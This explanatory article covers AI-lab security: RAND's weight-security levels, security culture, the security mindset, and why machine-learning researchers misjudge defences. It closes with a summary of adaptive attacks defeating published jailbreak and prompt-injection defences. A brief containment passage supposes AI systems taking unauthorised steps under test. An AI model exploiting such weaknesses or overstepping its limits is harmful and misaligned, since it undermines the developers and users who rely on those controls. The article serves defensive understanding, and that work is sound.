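# Security culture in AI research organisations, and teaching security thinking to machine-learning researchers

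## What does security mean in an AI research organisation?

Information security means protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from people who have no right to it. *Profiling the organizational Cybersecurity culture* reproduces a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that lists three properties to preserve: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the information), integrity (outsiders cannot alter it) and availability (its owners can use it when they need it). Banks and hospitals do this work, and so do AI companies, which here means the companies that train the most capable AI models. But people in AI also use the word "security" for two other jobs. The three jobs require different knowledge, and an organisation can be good at one and poor at the others.

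### Three jobs with one name

Security in an AI research organisation partly means protecting its users' data, source code, training methods and, above all, model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), explains that weights are an attractive target because training a model costs far more than running it. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) with a finished model. A thief avoids the training cost, as well as any monitoring and usage limits the company had put around the model.

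A second job is making machine-learning systems withstand attackers. The study of these attacks and defences is called adversarial machine learning. An attacker can make a system do what he wants without breaking in or stealing the weights. He can type into the same box as every other customer, hide instructions in a web page that the model will later read, or plant bad examples in data that the company will later train on.

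The remaining job is containment, which means keeping AI systems under test inside their limits. Developers give AI systems tools, let them write and run code, and test them in closed environments, so somebody has to make sure those environments are closed. The concern comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Until that work is finished, a system under test may take steps that nobody authorised, so containment has to hold even when no outsider is attacking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* treats strong security and containment as parts of one programme.

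The jobs do overlap. In "model extraction", an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers to many queries. RAND counts this among the ways to steal weights, although it looks like an attack on a machine-learning system. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that an internal coding assistant with wide access to a company's code may show employees secrets they don't have permission to see.

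Security specialists distinguish such cases with a threat model, which states what is protected, from whom, and what that adversary can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their report around the question of what protection an organisation would probably need to secure a given secret against an adversary of a given capability. "Secure" has no definite meaning unless the adversary is specified, since a laptop password that stops a curious flatmate is nearly worthless against an intelligence agency.

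Threats may also come from inside the organisation. An insider threat is harm that someone with authorised access does, on purpose or through carelessness. RAND notes that a large portion of insider risk comes from people who mean no harm but make mistakes.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the field's vocabulary for protecting model weights comes from the 2024 RAND report. Its team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, ranging from password guessing to a military takeover of the building. These fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access-control system, bypassing that system, attacks specific to AI, reaching protected data or networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence,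 which covers bribery, extortion and planting job candidates.

RAND defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation, and assigned each class a security level (SL).

| Level | What it should withstand | Size of the operation | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
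| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | $10 million |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion |

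RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them. Its claim for SL5, the highest level, is weaker: one could plausibly say that the system does so.

To decide which defence belongs at which level, the team asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. The score represents the rough chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company. In an example from RAND's summary, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, and the best-resourced state more than 80 per cent. A defence usually enters the framework at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it counters. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that worries only about criminals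 can leave those vectors aside.

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, since a thief needs only one way in. RAND therefore also asks for redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when the company is using them to serve customers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

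The framework's scores are pooled expert opinion. The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents the levels as guidelines, not as a compliance regime. The framework also defines attackers by headcount and budget, but the same money may buy more each year. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If he is right, a company will have to keep improving its defences to stay at the same security level.

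There is little public evidence about which security level (SL) companies have reached. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who works on a standard for SL5, gave her personal estimate that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

RAND's June 2024 revision of the report only added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and extended an appendix. The larger changes came in 2026 from two other documents. In May, Thiergart and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft (version 0.1) of a standard for the top level. MATS, a research fellowship programme, describes it as an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use.

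A July report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the framework from weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make models better. It lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, adds five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) and renames the original levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5). A company that thinks its weights are the likelier target might sensibly aim for WSL4 but only ISL2. Weights are enormous files that a company can gather on a few guarded machines, whereas an insight may fit into a few sentences and exists in code, in documents, on screens and in people's heads.

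### Security culture

Technical controls give limited protection to knowledge in people's heads, so writers on security turn to culture. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, defines it broadly in *Cyber Security Culture in organisations* (February 2018) as people's "knowledge, beliefs, perceptions, attitudes, assumptions, norms and values" about cybersecurity, and how these show in what people do with technology. *Cyber security culture principles* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines it more briefly as a shared sense among people in a workplace of what is "normal and valued" about security.

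The British NCSC's definition is more useful here than ENISA's. ENISA's list includes knowledge, which makes it hard to separate culture from training. NCSC defines culture in terms of the group and what it takes for granted. On that basis, security culture means the shared assumptions and habits that determine how people treat security when nobody is checking.

Security culture differs from a control, which is a rule or mechanism that permits, blocks or records an action. A locked door works whether or not people are careful. Culture also differs from a skill, which belongs to one person and leaves with that person. The security mindset, the habit of looking for ways an attacker could make a system fail, is closer to a skill. A company may employ twenty people who have it and still have a culture in which everyone else ignores them.

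Security culture is most closely related to safety culture, a term that spread from the nuclear industry after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Safety culture deals with accidents, whereas security culture deals with people who deliberately look for weaknesses. Both depend on people admitting mistakes, but safety favours telling everyone about a fault, while security sometimes has to limit who knows about it until it is fixed. In AI, "safety" also covers alignment research, so a team may care a great deal about safety and still be quite casual about protecting its model weights.

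### A checkpoint and a deadline

Suppose a researcher has results due on Friday. The company's machines are busy, so she wants to copy a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training) to her personal cloud account and run her tests there overnight. She means no harm and plans to delete the copy on Saturday, but until then anyone who gets into her account can take the model. RAND lists creating an additional, less secure copy of sensitive data as one of its 38 attack vectors.

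If an employee tries to copy model weights to her personal account, the controls she meets depend on the company's security level (SL). At SL1, the company trusts staff to keep sensitive data on its own systems, so a log records that her account opened the file, but nothing blocks the copy. At SL2, weights must stay on servers and must not be saved as ordinary files on arbitrary file systems. However, the company can enforce this partly by searching its network for stray copies afterwards, and that search would miss a copy in her personal account. RAND's threat model for SL2 also excludes insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level.

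At SL3, even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly and must work through an interface that resists copying. One of RAND's suggestions is to let researchers run any code on a sealed server but limit how much data can leave it, for example to one gigabyte per person per month. A single researcher would then need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could manage with a tenth of the file or less, and a tenth would take about eight years. It also suggests limiting the number of accounts, say to fifty. Fifty people pooling their quotas could extract that tenth in two months, so the number of account holders matters as much as the monthly limit.

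RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, need full access to the weights and don't work with any of its approved interfaces. Researchers who lose their tools the week before a deadline will look for a way round the control.

Security skill would help earlier, while the researcher is deciding what to do. She would see that the checkpoint is the whole asset and that her personal account is outside the company's logs and login rules. She might then notice that a smaller model would answer her question just as well. The engineer who builds the SL3 interface needs to be more suspicious and anticipate how people could misuse it. RAND points out that a function that returns a single weight on request looks harmless, but that anyone can call it repeatedly to extract the entire model.

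Now suppose that she has the skill, knows the rule and works at a company with SL1 controls. Her choice on Thursday night still depends on what the people around her do. If her manager made the same kind of copy last month and nobody minded, she will probably make hers. In a company with a stronger culture, she would expect a colleague to object, and she would ask the security team first because she expects a quick and usable answer. Her manager would sooner move the deadline than hint that she should get around the rule. NCSC's *The cyber security culture iceberg* (2025) describes some of the conditions for this, such as leaders who model secure behaviour, and rules that people from across the business help to write, with enough flexibility for other risks. If she has already made the copy, the culture also affects whether the company hears about it on Friday, or at all. RAND similarly recommends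 that staff at SL2 be able to report lost laptops easily and without blame.

Building the SL3 interface is a good alternative to relying on security culture for protecting weights, but a much weaker one for protecting training methods. RAND recommends enforcing policy through code wherever feasible, and cites the millions of emails sent to addresses in Mali (.ml) instead of the US military (.mil), a typing error that better attitudes would not prevent. But a researcher who cannot copy any files can still tell someone how her team trained the model. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat to insights, and the report lists casual conversations and conference presentations as major risks that technical controls alone cannot address.

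## What is the security mindset, and why is it hard to teach?

Rules and controls deal with dangers that somebody has already thought of. An organisation needs people with the security mindset to find the others. Some security specialists think this mindset is far harder to teach than technical knowledge, though they don't fully agree about what it is.

### Ants, SmartWater and harmless failures

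The best-known account is *The Security Mindset*, a March 2008 essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. He recalls opening an ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address so the company could post the ants. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address he wrote down.

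Schneier's other example is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner. People paint it on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first thought was that it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. The chemistry may be sound, but the scheme relies on an unstated assumption that only an object's owner would mark it. Anyone busy making the liquid work could easily miss this.

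Schneier describes the security mindset as thinking about how to make things fail, as an attacker would, whereas engineers think about how to make things work. People with this mindset can't walk into a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. They don't have to exploit the flaws they find, but someone who never thinks this way will miss most security problems.

Schneier thinks it is "far easier to teach someone domain expertise", such as cryptography, software security or even safecracking, than to teach a security mindset. He offers this as a general impression, without data. He has often wondered how much of the mindset is innate, but he does not say that it can't be taught, and he wrote the essay because a university course was trying to teach it.

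A student in that course had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name, and she asked how a thief might use this. Schneier considers whether the dealership would be liable, or its insurance would pay, a matter of domain expertise. For him, the important part was that she had first noticed something odd about getting her car back so easily.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He wrote that people with the mindset find the flaw in the ant story irritating even though a parcel of ants does nobody much harm. They want someone to fix it, and they remember it in case it matters later. Felten calls such cases, in which an adversary can cause an odd result but no direct damage, harmless failures. They deserve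 attention because a clever adversary can often combine several of them into something dangerous. One of his readers mentioned a notorious spammer whose critics had signed him up for catalogues on hundreds of websites, until paper mail swamped him. This is the ant trick on a larger scale, and it would work equally well against someone who had done nothing wrong.

Felten's own example is of companies that sent automatic emails and wanted no replies. They often gave a made-up sender address at a "do not reply" domain that they did not own, presumably thinking that any replies would disappear. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive them, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Felten sees two ways the companies could have avoided this. They could have thought hard about what might reach that address and realised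 that some of it was sensitive, or they could have decided that no good would come of sending mail to an unknown place, and stopped without working out the details. The second approach protects everyone, including people who are not clever enough to foresee the problem. Felten concludes that people should not rely much on their own cleverness, because somebody else is surely cleverer and more motivated.

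### Guarding an assumption or removing it

Felten's advice became the basis of a more ambitious theory. In November 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on AI alignment, published *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had alignment in mind, but most of his examples come from everyday computer security. In the dialogue, a security professional called Coral explains her work to Amber, a philanthropist who repeatedly comes close to understanding it.

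Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into an easier and a harder half, a division he says is his own and not standard among security professionals. The easier half is ordinary paranoia, which means imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. Many good programmers can do this, but some people, whom he calls happy innocents, cannot. For example, the inventor of a worthless cipher, when asked what could go wrong with it, may answer that someone could lose the password and never recover the data because the encryption is too strong. The harder half is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

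His main example is a computer that checks passwords against a stored file. An attacker who reads the file can log in as anyone. An ordinary paranoid programmer would hide the file in a specially protected area of the disk. The system is then safe as long as nobody can read that area. But the protective code is new and rarely runs, so it is more likely to contain bugs, and an attacker may be able to get data off the disk without going through it.

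Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and the attacker can look for it. Amber points out that the attacker now has to steal two things. Coral asks why Amber wouldn't then use seven keys and hide them in seven places.

Hiding seven keys on the same disk as the encrypted file is probably little safer than hiding one. An attacker who has read both the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so he can get the other six with almost no extra effort. If he has a one-in-ten chance of getting at each hiding place, his chance of collecting all seven keys remains close to one in ten. It would be about one in ten million if the chances were independent. The extra keys may even raise his chance, since every added piece of hiding code could contain the bug that lets him in.

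Coral's solution is to stop storing passwords. The system runs each password through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse in practice, and stores only the result. When a user logs in, the system hashes what she types and compares the two results. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, and typing one into the login box does not let him in. Hiding and encryption were both attempts to protect the assumption that nobody could read the stored secret, but a login system that uses hashing does not need that assumption.

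Coral still protects the file, in case someone has secretly broken the hash function. She also adds a salt, a random string combined with each password before hashing, so that an attacker has to work on every password separately. The system still isn't perfectly safe, because a user can choose "password" and an attacker with access to the computer's memory can catch a password just after the user types it. Hashing also assumes that nobody can reverse the function. That is a better assumption to rely on than the secrecy of the file, because cryptographers around the world try to break the standard hash functions, while only a company's own staff are likely to have examined where it hides the file.

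Yudkowsky suggests practising the deeper skill by writing down why one believes a system to be safe, using only neutral facts. "The attacker can't guess the password" doesn't qualify, because it just states the hoped-for result. Coral replaces it with two claims: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. Fifty bits of entropy means 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion, equally likely possibilities, so a trillion guesses have less than one chance in a thousand of succeeding. The trillion figure depends on smaller claims: the system accepts one guess per second on each connection, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections. Together, these limit the attacker to about 780 billion guesses.

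The written list also makes it easier to see when the argument fails. An attacker who has stolen the file of hashes can test guesses on his own machine, where the one-second delay does not apply. At a billion guesses per second, he could try all 2^50 possibilities for one password in about thirteen days. Yudkowsky's character Coral says she is "wildly guessing" that the exercise might train the deeper skill.

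Amber objects that hashing seems merely cleverer than hiding keys, not different in kind. Coral concedes that real categories are often fuzzy but maintains that the two involve different sorts of thinking. The dialogue can't settle this, since Yudkowsky wrote both parts. The password example is a strong argument that adding guards is often a poor substitute for a design that doesn't need them. It is weaker evidence about people, because any programmer can learn about hashing from a textbook, while Yudkowsky's claim about rare ability concerns those who could have invented it.

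### What practitioners say they do

Schneier, Felten and Yudkowsky all argue from examples. For *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues instead interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals and looked for common themes in their answers. The participants had read a minimal description of the mindset, drawn from existing literature, and strongly identified with it.

The researchers derived three connected activities from the interviews. Monitoring means watching for anomalies that might matter for security. Investigating means examining an anomaly to see whether there is a flaw behind it. Evaluating means judging how much the flaw matters in its wider setting. In the car dealership example, the student was monitoring when the easy handover struck her as odd, investigating when she worked out how a thief could exploit it, and evaluating when she asked whether the dealership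 ought to care.

According to Schoenmakers and colleagues, these activities develop in different ways and have different consequences for the people who practise them. Participants mostly spoke well of the mindset but also described strain on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships. The study shows how people who believe they have a security mindset describe it. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show that other engineers think differently or that the 21 participants were better at finding flaws.

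Of these activities, evaluation fits the earlier accounts least well. In his 2011 column *Security Think*, Steven Bellovin describes buying a router bit, a small, expensive cutting tool that the shop kept in a locked rack. The staff couldn't find the key, so one of them cut the packaging open with a knife. Bellovin paid at a self-service till and declined a bag, so he bypassed the device that would have switched off the anti-theft tag. The alarm sounded as he left, but nobody reacted. He counts several security failures in this story but is not sure that the system as a whole failed, because that depends on whether the shop loses more to theft than it would cost to fix the problem.

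Felten's advice to get rid of harmless failures, without first asking how harmful they are, seems to conflict with this. A commenter on Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, objected to treating every flaw as dangerous. He had worked for a consultancy that helped companies prevent fraud, and he suggested that banks may be reasonable to accept a small yearly loss instead of paying for elaborate precautions. He argued that treating every flaw as dangerous might suit the design of one piece of software, but not the security budget of a large organisation. Cost probably explains most of the disagreement. A company can change the sender address on its emails for almost nothing, so it needn't estimate the danger first. Retraining every shop assistant is expensive, so somebody has to ask whether it is worth the money.

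Schneier counts questions of liability and insurance as domain expertise, whereas the interviewees treated evaluation as part of the mindset. Their broader definition therefore includes knowledge about costs and consequences, which a course can teach like any other subject. The difficulty Schneier has in mind lies mainly in monitoring, before anyone has said there is anything to look for.

### Why teaching it might be difficult

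Yudkowsky thinks the skill is largely tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot fully put it into words. If a few slogans could turn readers into good security designers, Coral says, the internet would look very different. *The analyst mindset*, a Baylor University thesis, reports that even skilled digital forensic analysts, who investigate break-ins to computer networks, often cannot explain how they find the intruder. Their work differs from spotting flaws in a design, but it is similar enough to make Yudkowsky's claim plausible.

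People can still teach tacit skills. Most children learn to swim with an instructor and enough time in the water, though nobody learns it from a description. If the security mindset is tacit, that is a stronger argument against lectures than against teaching in general. Teachers may also have added to the vagueness. *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity* (2016) criticises the usual definition of adversarial thinking, "the ability to think like a hacker", as too simple to yield learning outcomes. Teachers who can't say what students should be able to do by the end of a course will also struggle to tell whether it has worked.

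Another possible reason is that a prevented attack looks the same as no attack. One reader of Yudkowsky's first dialogue, who had recently taken a computer-security class, said that as a result, people won't be promoted for silently preventing an attack and probably won't be fired for enabling one. The reader had joined a company just after a major data breach. The company had hired expensive consultants to check its code, but it set up no security team and neglected a basic step that would have stopped the same flaw from recurring.

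It can be as hard to tell whether people are good at security as whether their work has succeeded. In the second dialogue, Coral complains about websites that require capital letters, digits and punctuation in passwords. Such a rule accepts "Password1!" and rejects a string of random words that would be much harder to guess, yet it impresses customers and investors. These difficulties help to explain why companies neglect security and why employees see little reason to learn it, but not why a willing student would struggle in a classroom, where a teacher can give marks for every flaw the student finds.

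Late feedback is a more serious problem. A programmer who makes an ordinary mistake often sees the program crash within minutes. If she leaves a security hole, an attacker may take years to find it, or may never find it, and she learns nothing in the meantime. A commenter on Schneier's essay once worked for a firm that controlled heating in public buildings by computer. Anyone could dial in without a password, and he warned his boss that a caller could disable the alarms on a school boiler and blow up the school. The boss did nothing until the release of *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Even when there is a warning, people may have stopped paying attention, as Bellovin found when he set off the shop's alarm. Learning security on the job is therefore slow and unreliable. A course can provide faster feedback by letting students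 attack a prepared system and see at once whether they have got in.

Schneier's explanation is that builders learn to make things work. Engineers objected in the comments on both his essay and Felten's reply. They said good engineers think about failure all the time, and one cited Henry Petroski, whose books treat engineering as the art of foreseeing failure. Another commenter answered that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood under a building or lightning on a power line, whereas in security an attacker chooses the failure.

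Yudkowsky uses numbers to show how much this matters. Take a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows 2^8000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2400. Suppose that 10^100 of them, or one in every 10^2300, make it misbehave. If the program received a billion random inputs per second, it would not meet a bad one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program does not choose inputs at random and may be able to work out a bad one in an afternoon. Tests that are adequate against chance failures may therefore be very weak evidence that the program can withstand an attack.

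But the distinction does not show that engineers are incapable of adversarial thinking. An engineer who commented on Felten's post said that he models failures as deliberate attacks even when there is no attacker, because this is the best way to do his job. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* examined what software developers write on two question-and-answer sites, found that they questioned assumptions and thought adversarially, and concluded that developers already have the right mindset about threats. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who discuss phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords) on such sites are already thinking about attackers, and Schneier is concerned with what builders notice when nobody has raised the subject.

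The security mindset may be hard to teach partly because builders' attention is on building. A programmer who had founded his own company, and so also handled its security, told Schneier that he could not build things and break them on the same day, and that trying to do both gave him a headache. If his experience is typical, many builders can think like attackers but rarely do so while building.

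The remaining reason is a shortage of teaching material. Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued that courses spent too much time on components such as cryptography and firewalls and too little on how to combine them. In practice, a specialist may have to secure an application that runs on several dozen computers, includes purchased programs with incompatible security models, and exchanges data with a very old COBOL system. He thought case studies could teach this, but organisations rarely publish complete designs, and he had not yet seen a textbook that tried to teach it.

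Open-source projects publish their code, which helps, but code seldom records the threat model, the alternatives the designers rejected or the shortcuts staff take when they can't find the key. Bellovin's complaint is probably still fair to that extent, though organisations could change this if they wanted to. He wrote that the really hard problem for most people is instead thinking like a bad guy, such as seeing how two independent components can together create a vulnerability.

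### Talent or training?

Any of these obstacles could make the mindset slow to teach even if it is not inborn. Yudkowsky gives talent a larger role but still leaves room for training. In his second dialogue, Coral describes the mindset as a talent distinct from both general intelligence and programming ability. Amber has invested in a company that builds trading drones, and its brilliant founder, Mr Topaz, sees no need to worry about people tricking them, since nobody is going to program the drones to give money away. Coral calls the case hopeless because, she says, someone who does not show even ordinary paranoia without prompting cannot do security at all. In the first dialogue she is more moderate. She says that talent benefits greatly from training and practice, and she warns readers who doubt themselves against assuming that they lack it.

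Coral's main evidence is the state of the internet, which she thinks would be much safer if intelligence or programming skill brought the security mindset with it. The reader who had taken the computer-security class was right to find this unconvincing, because capable programmers would also produce insecure software if they worked for companies that cared more about features, schedules and profit. The same reader quoted Schneier's long-standing argument that software companies would improve security if the law made them liable for flaws. If that is right, much of the problem comes from what companies reward, and it would persist even if every programmer had the security mindset.

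The reader also reported that exam scores in one security class formed a single peak. If people either have the talent or lack it, one might expect two peaks, a low one and a high one.

A single peak is weaker evidence than it seems, because two distinct groups can produce one if their averages are close enough. Suppose that half the students have the talent and average 75 points, the other half average 60, and scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The combined scores would still form one peak, because two such groups show separate peaks only when their averages differ by more than two standard deviations, here 20 points. If the talent is as rare as Yudkowsky believes, a class might contain only one or two people who have it, too few to form a visible second peak.

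The exam also probably tested a good deal of what Schneier calls domain expertise, since by the reader's own account the class mixed particular technical flaws with general principles. Young and Krishnamurthi (2021), in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, asked a more relevant question, whether students in an introductory course could meaningfully analyse systems far beyond their technical knowledge. Even if an exam measured the mindset perfectly, the shape of the score distribution would not show where the mindset comes from. The distribution of women's height, which depends heavily on genes, has one peak, and so do the distributions of many skills that people learn by practice. The scores are slight evidence against a sharp division between people who have the mindset and people who don't, but they are not evidence about whether anyone is born with it. Finding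 that out would require testing the same people before and after training.

Studies of people already working in the field are not decisive either. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* summarises earlier research in which superiors rated 139 people in various cybersecurity jobs. The best predictors of a good rating were an orientation towards learning (a correlation of 0.32), conscientiousness (0.30) and problem-solving ability (0.29). Even the strongest of these accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings. Technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with ratings, which fits Schneier's view that knowledge is not what distinguishes good specialists. However, superiors' ratings are at best a rough measure of the security mindset.

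The same summary mentions a study of military personnel, which found that those in cybersecurity were more suspicious than others and that their suspiciousness increased with years of service in such roles. The work may have made them more suspicious, or more trusting people may have left for other jobs.

Some people may have the ability but avoid using it. Yudkowsky himself allows that people who can't take an attacker's view may have an instinctive "off-switch" for it rather than lack the mental equipment. There are also social reasons not to think this way. One commenter told Schneier that people sometimes reacted to the commenter's analyses by saying that only a criminal would think like that, and were less bothered by the poor security the analyses had pointed out. Schoenmakers and colleagues heard about similar tension at work. A manager might therefore get more security thinking from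 existing staff by thanking them for awkward questions than by using a talent test.

Yudkowsky's advice to ordinary paranoids applies whoever is right about talent. They should learn the standard deeper solutions, such as hashing, ask a professional to check their reasoning, and listen to the answer. But they first have to find a competent professional, and Coral doubts that people without the mindset can recognise those who have it.

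A commenter on the second dialogue described a large medical-equipment company that made one of its own developers, by then a manager, its head of security. He hired consultants, took courses and went to hacker conferences, and after some years he could judge the consultants' work and recruit real specialists. This is one person's recollection of one company, and nobody measured what the man had learned. It suggests that a capable outsider can learn to recognise the skill, given several years and a budget that allows for mistakes. The commenter knew of another big company that had trained its security staff in the same way, but they grew tired of having so little influence and left to work in security elsewhere.

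## Why do machine-learning researchers in particular find it difficult?

Machine-learning researchers are builders, so like other engineers they tend to focus on what makes a system work. They also have a difficulty specific to their field, which comes from how it tests whether a method works. A researcher runs a new method on a fixed set of examples, reports the share it got right and compares that figure with earlier ones. This procedure has served machine learning very well, but it produces misleading results about security. Researchers may not notice, because these results look just like the ones they have always relied on.

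### Average case and worst case

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) observe in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* that academics typically try to beat a particular benchmark, or standard collection of test examples, while people in industry have a performance target and care less about how they reach it. In both cases the score is usually an average. A model that gets 9,900 of 10,000 test examples right has an accuracy of 99 per cent. As long as future inputs resemble the test examples, users can expect about one error in a hundred, and it rarely matters which hundred examples the model got wrong.

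In security, it matters a great deal that an attacker can choose the model's inputs. Suppose a spam filter classifies 99 per cent of test emails correctly. A spammer who finds one message that gets through can send it a million times, and has no reason to send any that the filter catches. The filter still scores 99 per cent on the test, but it stops none of his mail.

The average-case standard measures how likely a model is to make a mistake on an input drawn at random from the same source as the test set. The worst-case standard depends on whether any input an attacker could submit produces the mistake he wants. A model that hardly ever makes mistakes on random inputs can still have such an input.

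An average score is a fair guide to how well a program reads handwriting, because handwriting doesn't change in response to the program. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, as in Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte example, so an average score is a poor guide to how a defence will hold up against them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that a model tuned too closely to known examples may still be of some use on ordinary tasks, but that a security system cannot count on this. A defence's benchmark score therefore measures only how it performs against one list of attacks, and attackers can use others.

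Asking the security department for help solves only part of the problem, because some of its standard methods fit machine learning badly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) gives the examples of checking for invalid inputs and updating software to remove a flaw. A booking form can reject a date of birth in the year 3000, but it is much less clear what an invalid input would be for a system that accepts any English sentence. A programmer can often repair an ordinary bug by changing a few lines of code, but a model's mistake may come from millions of weights at once, and retraining to remove it may introduce others.

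### What 99 per cent is worth

Suppose a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts, and an attacker makes n independent attempts. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n. This passes 50 per cent at the 69th attempt and reaches 63 per cent at 100 attempts and 99.3 per cent at 500. At one attempt per minute, the attacker could make 500 in a little over eight hours.

A researcher might respond by improving the defence until it stops 99.9 per cent of attacks. On a benchmark, that is a tenfold reduction in errors, and it would make a respectable paper. But an attacker with 500 attempts would still have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the defence would have to let through only about one attempt in 50,000, and a benchmark with a few hundred attacks is far too small to measure such a rate.

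Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. An attacker who submits the same text 500 times to a system that always treats it the same way has made only one attempt, so the formula overstates his chances. It understates the chances of a competent attacker, who can learn from each failure. Suppose each failure raises his next chance by a tenth of a percentage point, from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, then 1.2 per cent, and so on. After 100 attempts, his chance of at least one success is 99.8 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

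The attacker can do better still if he knows how the defence works. An attack designed with this knowledge is called an adaptive attack. If the designers have published their defence, the attacker can run a copy on his own machine, practise on it as often as he likes, and send the real system only the version that worked. Limiting each customer to ten attempts a day would then do little to stop him.

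The 99 per cent in this calculation usually comes from a list of known attacks. If the attacker's first idea is not on that list, it may have far more than a 1 per cent chance of success.

### Defences that failed once somebody tried

Researchers have seen this happen repeatedly. The early cases mostly concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a model misclassify them. Researchers published many defences for image classifiers and tested them with standard attack programs. These programs typically follow the gradient, a calculation of how to change each pixel to push the model towards a mistake.

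*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a common way for such tests to go wrong. Some defences made the gradient useless to the attack program without removing the misleading images. These defences looked strong, but an attacker using another method could still find the images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) argues that testers have to tailor the attack to each defence. Nasr and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at leading conferences.

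So the lesson was available before researchers turned to defending large language models. These models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model work against its user.

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against these attacks, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

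Two of the defences simply emphasised the user's real task in the text given to the model. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the team's adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. The team also tried four detectors, which are separate programs that look for suspicious text. Three failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the best, PIGuard, failed 71 per cent of the time.

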